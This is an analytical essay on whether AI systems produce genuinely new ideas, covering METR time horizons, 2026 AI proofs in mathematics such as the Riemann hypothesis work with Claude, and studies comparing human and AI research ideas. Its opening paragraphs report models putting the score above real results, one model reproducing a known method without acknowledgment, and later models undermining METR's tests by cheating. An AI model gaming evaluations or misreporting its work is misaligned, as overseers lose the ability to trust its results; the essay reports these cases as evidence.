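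In Nelson and Narens's terms, this was good monitoring with bad control. Owen and Bye can't tell how far it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, a better assessor would not have helped, because the models had already assessed their work correctly and training had apparently led them to prioritize the score. Arnold's account requires a model that notices a fake result and then tries to get a real one.

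Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test no longer measured their originality. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also began to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly, even though it had probably seen evidence in training that the method works. No model matched the original result, even when researchers supplied the paper.

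### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known figures on long tasks. Its unit is the time a human expert would need, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a member of METR's staff, explains. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has the form

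*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Together these imply that *b* is about 0.8, which gives the following success rates.

| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
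|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

So a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with two-hour tasks, or that it can't do longer ones. The horizon also reflects more than how long a model can work without making a mistake. If GPT-5 failed only because it made mistakes at a steady rate, it would succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks. It actually reaches 80% only on 25-minute tasks, so it must fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

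By early 2026 horizons were several times longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning uses a large share of developers' computing power.

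The figures for individual models are rough. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the set, leaving few harder ones to test it on. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. METR has added longer ones, but later in 2026 the strongest models began to exceed the test's range or undermine it by cheating, according to Metavert. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) said that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

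The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would put the horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

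A steady increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't mean steady progress in the difficulty of those tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

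For Arnold's purposes, the larger problem is that the tasks give earlier feedback than research does. A programmer on a 12-hour job can usually tell by the third hour whether it's going well, because parts of the program run, while a researcher may work for months without any such sign. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this finding mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

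Models have also begun to learn from their own practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou tested models on ten playthroughs of a board game. Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 were the first to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. This requires working out what went wrong and then playing differently, so it is better evidence of Arnold's metacognitive loop than a long horizon is. However, players do get feedback from the game on how they did.

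### Whether novelty follows

This suggests that models' self-monitoring and persistence were weak when Arnold wrote and are improving quickly, but are still limited. His argument also depends on the claim that originality will develop along with them.

Johannes Kepler is a good example for him. In the early 1600s, Kepler had a model of Mars's orbit that disagreed with some of Tycho Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Earlier astronomers would have accepted that error. Kepler knew that Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that, so he discarded years of work and kept going until he found that the orbit was an ellipse. Greek mathematicians had studied ellipses nearly two thousand years before, so Kepler seems to have needed only to take the error seriously and be unusually persistent, without any special ability to create concepts.

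The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier was just as careful. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and he calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. Astronomers in Berlin looked there in 1846 and found Neptune. Le Verrier then found that Mercury's orbit was drifting too, and in 1859 he proposed that unseen matter closer to the Sun was the cause. Astronomers spent decades searching there for a planet they called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

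Le Verrier noticed both problems and pursued both. His concepts were adequate only for the first, and he could not have discovered this by being more careful. Some astronomers did blame the theory instead of looking for another planet, as Arnold could say a better monitor would eventually have done. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which gave the right drift for Mercury. The Moon's motion later ruled this out. Hall was right to suspect the law of gravity, but the best he could do with the concepts he had was to adjust a number in it.

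Benson-Tilsen can also cite young children as evidence. In 1970 John Flavell and colleagues showed children rows of pictures and asked how many they could remember. Many of the nursery-school children expected to remember all ten but remembered far fewer. Children of that age also give up easily and seldom make plans, yet on his view they constantly form concepts. If so, the monitoring and persistence that Arnold describes can't be the source of concepts, though they may determine which adults use concepts well.

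This depends on what counts as monitoring. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed some 11-month-old babies a toy that seemed to pass through a wall, and others a toy that seemed to float. The first group tended to bang the toy, and the second tended to drop it. A baby can't predict its own memory, but it can notice that something has violated its expectations and run a suitable test. Arnold could reasonably say that this is the earliest form of the loop he means, and that it looks like part of how children build concepts.

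A better assessor can also make things worse. In the calculation with fifty approaches, recognising hopeless ones after an hour cut the work from 500 hours to 59, assuming the assessor never rejected the approach that works. If it wrongly rejects that approach half the time, the search takes about 109 hours, still far less than 500. If it does so 99% of the time, the search takes about 5,000 hours, ten times as long as with no assessor. An assessor trained on past successes is most likely to make this mistake with an idea unlike any of them. For example, most sixteenth-century mathematicians took the square root of a negative number as a sign that the calculation had gone wrong.

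A system can be careful and persistent while working within a fixed set of concepts, as Le Verrier was, and being careful may even keep it from going beyond them. Arnold's best reply is that nobody has yet seen what a model does when it is good at being both careful and persistent. Failures like Fable 5.1's happen too early in the process to show whether the model also lacks ideas.

InnovationEval could separate the two. Its models failed both with and without the SDPO paper, so the missing idea explains only part of the shortfall so far. Once a model can match the full result when given the paper, an equally strong model that has never seen SDPO should attempt the task with the same computing power. If the second model gets most of the gain with its own method, Arnold's prediction will have passed a fair test. If it runs hundreds of honest, well-chosen experiments and only adjusts an existing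 method, better monitoring and more patience will not have been enough.

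## What the AI mathematics of 2026 contains

InnovationEval gave each model one chance to invent one technique. Mathematics offers much more evidence, because AI systems settled some of its best-known open problems in 2026. The difficulty of those problems isn't good evidence for either side, because a proof can go unfound for a century and still consist of known steps in an order nobody had tried. Benson-Tilsen's position would be hard to defend if one of the AI proofs depended on a definition, object or method that a model had made, and if mathematicians then began using it for other things.

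### Counterexamples from May to September

In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. In a square grid with sides of length 1, nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance, so there are about 2*n* pairs. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a more common distance became the unit. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the original grid has sixteen others at a distance of √65. Making that distance the unit gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any power of *n* above the first, such as *n*^1.01,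 the count stays below that power once *n* is large enough. The model showed that for some such power, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least that many pairs.

The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems larger than the whole numbers. The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) argues that an expert in that subject who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But most people expected the conjecture to be true, so no such expert had a reason to look. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, noted that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He also thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

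This is a very good example of what Arnold expected from a machine with broad knowledge and good search. The combination was also less remote than it sounds, because sums of two squares are part of number theory and Erdős's grid is the simplest of the number systems in question.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a transformation made from polynomials scales every small region by the same non-zero factor, another polynomial transformation undoes it. For instance, sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) leaves every area unchanged, and sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²) undoes it. According to the August essay, checking the counterexample was quick, but finding it among a huge number of possibilities was hard. The AI seems to have found it by combining learned intuition with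 extensive computer search.

The essay sorts the AI results up to that point into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It counts spotting an unexpected connection as a form of creativity, but says no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

Bigger results soon followed. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts the argument that the announcement set off about how much credit people and machines each deserved. The same week, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published similar breakdowns ("blow-ups") for several related equations in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

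Terence Tao (2026) traced the strategy behind Alpöge and Buckmaster's work to two human mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy is to add small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The slower flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate, and they then serve as the background for the next, finer set. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a somewhat rough outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster made it perfectly smooth, with what Tao calls significant AI input.

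### OpenAI's October manuscripts

Reports of OpenAI's 6 October release give different totals because they count different things. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) counts 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems, so many problems had more than one paper. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results. The extra five may come from problems that produced two results each, and the difference does not affect the argument about concepts.

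Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That makes the success rate about 9%, counting partial progress as success. This is high for open problems, but the model made no progress worth reporting on the rest.

OpenAI signed the papers with the company's name and listed no human authors. This makes their originality harder to judge, because readers can't ask an author where an idea came from. Mathematicians have to work it out from the text. They gave one of the 722 manuscripts that much attention immediately, but most of the others will probably never get it.

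### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function,

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler found that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function contains information about how the primes are spread out. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which can be drawn as points on a plane. The places where the extended function equals zero determine how evenly the primes are distributed. Apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, all the zeros have a real part (their left-to-right position) between 0 and 1, and Riemann thought this real part was always exactly 1/2.

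A zero with real part *β* adds a ripple of size roughly *x*^*β* to the count of primes up to *x*. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, whose ripples would be almost as large as the count itself. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof puts every zero within 3/8 of Riemann's line, so no zero has a real part above 7/8.

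The table shows roughly how far the true count of primes could stray from the standard estimate under each result, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Counting primes up to | Number of primes | Possible error with 7/8 | Possible error with 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^40 | about 10^38 | 10^35 | 10^20 |
| 10^80 | about 5 × 10^77 | 10^70 | 10^40 |
| 10^160 | about 3 × 10^157 | 10^140 | 10^80 |

The weaker bound is far from the best possible, but many applications need only an error smaller than *x* by some fixed power. This is why Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the quasi version. In the same article, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University calls the proof AI's most significant achievement in mathematics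 up to then, "by quite a margin".

Specialists have examined this proof in detail, so their opinion of its ideas is worth more than first impressions. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relies on previously hidden connections between old concepts and needed no new ones. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques the proof uses.

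Two of the people best placed to find the proof had some of its ingredients in their own papers and didn't combine them, which is evidence against the view that recombination is the easy part. For a problem this important, choosing the right old ideas was nearly the whole difficulty, as Arnold's account predicts. Benson-Tilsen can say that the problem was more algebraic than number theorists had realised.

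"No new concepts" is also a judgment about the ideas a proof combines. A connection between two old ideas is sometimes named later and becomes a tool, as Euler's points and lines did after he solved the Königsberg bridge problem. Specialists can recognise the ideas in a proof within two weeks, but it takes longer to find out what the connection between them is useful for.

### A machine's method that people took up

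Another argument from the October release comes closer to passing that test. It ruled out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros, extremely close to 1, of functions related to zeta. The argument was interesting mostly for its method, since another proof gave a strictly stronger theorem. On 19 October Tao published a sketch of a proof that Siegel zeros don't exist. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed that people use AI to explore such arguments in a more familiar setting, to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

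He chose the tenth discriminant problem as the setting. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew of nine number systems of a certain kind in which every number factorises into primes in only one way. By 1934 mathematicians had proved that there could be at most one more. A tenth would have implied the existence of a Siegel zero. Later in the twentieth century, mathematicians ruled out the tenth by other means. Because the answer is known, people can use the problem to see what a new argument does.

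Alpöge also studied the Siegel argument and recognised it as a version, missing an important part, of a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969. Six weeks after OpenAI's release, he announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that grew partly out of this observation. So at least one argument written by a model has already led mathematicians to new work. But a strict sceptic would count the argument as recombination, because Alpöge describes it as a partial version of a human method.

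### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic had already tried the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in the summer. Claude failed but produced a new result about the zeros, which Anthropic offered as evidence that models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The successful attempt relied much more on a person. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Leo Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results.

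Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. The proof requires showing that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. Stepanov builds a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, so the equation has at most *D* solutions. He lowers this limit by making each solution a repeated root, as 3 is for (*x* − 3)². If each solution is a root of multiplicity *m*, there are at most *D*/*m* solutions. With a degree of 10,000 and a multiplicity of 50, the limit falls from 10,000 solutions to 200.

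Derivatives reveal multiplicity, because a repeated root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative. But a whole number such as 7 has no derivative in this sense, so there was no obvious counterpart of multiplicity for whole numbers, and the Siegel argument lacked one.

Alpöge and Claude found a substitute, the theta lift, which is a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one extra unit of multiplicity. Alpöge says he chose the analogy and steered the work towards the right setting. He credits Claude with the step he thinks will most astonish mathematicians, chaining together about √*X* theta lifts to study the primes up to *X*. For primes up to a million, that is about a thousand lifts. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Quanta Magazine.

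This is the closest the year's mathematics came to reforging a concept. Multiplicity had a clear meaning for polynomials but none for whole numbers. The proof gives it a new definition that serves the same purpose, much as algebraists kept the rules of arithmetic when they admitted the square root of −1. The result may well qualify as a new concept by Asvin G.'s standard, which counts anything that reshapes a search. But it isn't clear who formed it, because Alpöge already had the analogy with Stepanov, and a smaller case where part of it worked, before Claude proposed the long chain.

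His account also warrants some caution because it is brief and very informal, and he admits he hasn't mastered parts of the mathematics involved. One expert told Quanta Magazine, "It reads like it was written by an insane person", and said that only the computer-checked proof made it worth taking seriously.

### A correct proof that nobody had read

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

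A theorem's statement can also contain a hidden problem, since no program can check whether a definition means what mathematicians think it means. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and many people had already examined it. Alpöge and Claude wrote the statements about related functions themselves. All the statements use standard vocabulary, so any new concept must be in the millions of lines that follow.

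*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes those lines. The argument has three steps. The first is a hard estimate, which shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to *x* can't rise much above √*x* throughout long stretches of numbers. Second, a zero of the zeta function with a real part greater than 1/2 would push the sums above this limit somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero. Third, zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line at 1/2, so there are none on the left either. The last two steps are textbook reasoning, so any originality must lie in the estimate. Besides theta lifts, the estimate uses established tools from several other parts of number theory.

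Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the proof's Lean code. The rest builds tools, many of them established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. Only one of more than 175,000 files contained any comments. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting whatever the final theorem didn't use, but they could remove at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

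On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of about 300,000. The compact version is roughly 230 times shorter than the original. Claude may have helped to find good definitions, which can shorten a proof enormously, or the original may simply have contained a lot that the proof didn't need. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge guessed most of the original would turn out to be unnecessary. He also admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, and the real figure was about 60,000. Cutting unnecessary steps takes less insight than reorganising a theory, and the line count can't show how much of each the rewrite involved.

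Jay estimates from the 250,000 pages that the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. With the corrected figure, the same calculation gives about 310 pages, which is long for a paper but normal for a book.

Readable accounts of the proof have started to appear. Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the hard estimate and reduces that estimate to thirteen smaller statements, which it doesn't yet prove. It also lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. This suggests that someone could look for new concepts by taking the definitions in the compact version, removing those that match published ones, and seeing which of the rest the proof relies on most.

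### What experts make of its ideas

Opinions on the ideas in the proof are still provisional. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks this result as the least "digested" of three new ones. On a first look, he thought it drew on much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a large network of proven and conjectured links between number theory and symmetry. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying it used most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

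The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians so far see no new kind of mathematics in the proof, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. The comparison doesn't fit very well, since Deep Blue had an exact list of legal moves to search, and nobody had given Claude a list that included thousand-step chains of theta lifts. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". Both descriptions could be right, because a proof can contain new ideas, such as a new use for theta lifts, without introducing a new kind of mathematics.

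Tao's predictions show how hard it is to know in advance what a problem needs. Zador recounts that in March Tao said a problem like this would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October Tao said that it was beyond current AI, and suggested that people and machines together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. If the proof needed only such a connection, Tao's March prediction about the mathematics was right, though his October estimate of when machines could help was off by about 24 years.

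Benson-Tilsen had hoped that someone with a better feel for mathematics than his could predict which problems are algebraic. Tao, whose feel for mathematics few people can better, allowed for both possibilities. This makes the idea of an algebraic part much less useful for forecasting, though it doesn't refute it.

A human attempt announced the same day might have provided a comparison. A year earlier than planned, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after the posting, Vakil added a note saying that several people had found problems in the draft with the help of different AI models. If Masullo's proof had held up, mathematicians could have checked whether it needed concepts that the AI proof avoided. They can't learn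 this from a draft with reported gaps, because the missing steps may be the ones that need a new idea.

People could read Masullo's draft and so found its problems, while Alpöge's proof, which is written in code, is certainly correct but hard to learn from. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of Alpöge's proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

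Even when a machine's proof comes with a readable version, the two may differ. Torres describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Anyone looking for new concepts in the written proof could therefore be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must give people insight they can share, so the Lean code doesn't count as one. Such insight is reasonable to want from mathematics, but requiring it doesn't help with the dispute over novel thinking, since the code could depend on an idea that nobody yet understands. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, because "human mathematicians move only at biological speeds".

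### Results from late November and December

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came three days after Alpöge's announcement. They concern two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but it relies on cancellation made possible by the minus signs. The theorem is that no similarly efficient shortcut exists for the permanent. Such a proof normally seems to need new ideas, because it has to exclude every possible method of calculation, including ones nobody has thought of. But the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was also commonly thought to need new ideas.

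On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that transforms the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space inside it that the operator maps into itself. For example, one operator on infinite lists of numbers shifts every entry one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. Lists that start with 0 still start with 0 after the shift, so they form an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every operator of a broad class has one. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal model found an operator that has none. Per Enflo had constructed such operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier, but not on Hilbert space, the most important case. The paper is short enough for specialists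 to read in a day or two, so they should be able to say fairly soon how much its construction draws on Enflo's.

Two days later an internal OpenAI model produced exotic four-dimensional spheres. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes these as spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. A rough analogy is a map that preserves which points are near each other but always has a crease somewhere.

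The history of exotic spheres shows why counterexamples shouldn't be treated as a lesser kind of mathematics. John Milnor found the first ones, in seven dimensions, in 1956 while studying something else. For a while he thought he had made a mistake or found a space that wasn't a sphere. The explanation was that one space can carry several incompatible notions of smoothness, and mathematicians built much of a new field on that idea. OpenAI's model has produced a mathematical object, but whether it can also explain what the object means, as Milnor did with his, is a separate test.

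### Whether models build theories

The year's results fit more than one interpretation. Recombination may be able to solve much more than sceptics thought, and the quasi-Riemann proof is the best evidence for this. Or the problems may have had unusually large algebraic parts, which is how Benson-Tilsen would probably describe the same proof. The two interpretations differ mainly in what they imply for the thousands of problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve in October. If recombination is enough, stronger models should keep solving more of them with proofs that contain no new definitions. If the solved problems were just the algebraic ones, progress should slow and leave some problems unsolved even by stronger models.

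Some proofs may also already contain new concepts that nobody has read closely enough to notice. This is most plausible for the Riemann proof, where Alpöge's description of the theta lifts gives a specific place to look. It is less plausible for the quasi-Riemann proof, whose readers included people who had developed its methods. But as a general defence of machine originality, this argument has the same fault as calling every solved problem algebraic, because somebody can always say the concept is in a part nobody has read.

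Kit Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 was brilliant and unexpected, but it followed the existing rules of Go, so in Boden's terms it was exploratory creativity. Most of what experts have described in the 2026 proofs is also exploratory.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) says that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples its residue. He draws on William Thurston, who compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Collas accepts that machines now produce the residue at a rapidly falling cost. For example, OpenAI's solutions to ten long-open problems in August took about $2,000 of computing each. But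 somebody has to decide which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names, and he wrote in August that no system yet did this. In his view, a counterexample rules out a wrong direction but doesn't show where to look next.

Milnor's spheres are a good reply to that last point. Collas's wider argument also combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that machines don't yet choose definitions, is about what they can do, and a single good example could overturn it. The second, that understanding is the real product, can't count against machines in the same way, because he defines understanding as human from the start and sets aside whether a machine could have any. He knows of nothing that would prevent a system from proposing its own definitions, and says he wouldn't bet against scale. If one did, he would still want people to recognise which definitions were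 good.

McBurnett quotes Tao's view that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting results, until each one is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". New definitions often appear at this stage, when someone tries to explain why an ugly argument works. Models could contribute here too. Sernau's team made an early attempt with Claude, producing a readable rewrite of the Riemann proof. Number theorists will be able to judge whether its organisation helps them or only makes the proof shorter.

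Daniel Litt suggested in February that generalising in small steps for long enough might be sufficient, and his suggestion looks stronger after this autumn. OpenAI's model produced an argument about Siegel zeros, Alpöge saw what it lacked, and six weeks later he and Claude had supplied the missing part and proved the Riemann hypothesis. But a person connected the two results. Alpöge had studied number theory since his student days with the Riemann hypothesis in mind, and he knew Stepanov's method well enough to recognise it in an argument that lacked its most important feature. Such recognition is a large part of theory building, and the proof doesn't show whether Claude could have done it without him.

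Collas gives a reason to think this would be hard to train. A developer could teach a model to rank definitions, but only by measures that already exist. Mathematicians value a definition for what others later build with it. People can't see that far ahead either. When Bombelli set out his rules for imaginary numbers, he had only his own judgment and a cubic equation that the rules solved correctly.

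## New ideas where nothing checks the answer automatically

Mathematicians can quickly verify a proof with a proof checker, though they may wait decades to learn whether a definition was worth making. Programmers can run a program and time it. But a biologist with a new hypothesis has to grow cells, treat them and wait, and in some fields researchers can rely only on their colleagues' opinions.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that AI systems have made progress on old problems in mathematics and program search by generating huge numbers of candidates, which works because checking each one costs almost nothing. In biomedicine, every test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. A program that checks one candidate a second can check about 31 million in a year. A laboratory that needs two weeks for each experiment can run 26 in that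 time, or 2,600 if it runs a hundred at once.

The results are also less certain. Suppose one drug candidate in a hundred works, and a laboratory test passes 80% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. A candidate that passes has only about a 7.5% chance of working. A data flywheel that trained on everything that passed would therefore be training mostly on candidates that don't work.

If models do worse in these fields, they may be just as inventive there as in mathematics but get too little feedback to show it. Or they may be unable to form the concepts those fields need, in which case better feedback wouldn't help much.

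### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The best controlled evidence comes from a pair of studies at Stanford University. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for improving language models through better prompts. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

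The contest was uneven. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the AI sampled extensively while each person contributed a single idea. The AI generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and entered only those it ranked highest. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

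In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher got a random idea from the topics they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether the ideas came from the AI or a person.

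| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, erasing the AI's early advantage. The AI's ideas ended up rated below the human ones, but with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance.

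Much of the fall occurred because reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work, and later reviewers could see that it hadn't. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because an idea doesn't become less original by failing. Perhaps some reviewers recognised a familiar technique once they could see the code and the comparisons behind a title like "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting". Six of the AI's proposals had also impressed reviewers partly by promising studies with human judges, which Si and colleagues replaced with automatic scoring to save money. That change could have lowered the scores too, but the conclusions stayed the same when they left those six out.

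These ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting. In a more recent paper, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that people and models produce. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, then gave nine models the earlier papers' titles and abstracts and asked for a new idea. Connecting separate lines of work was the main motive for 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Merging existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. People more often set out to explain or measure something.

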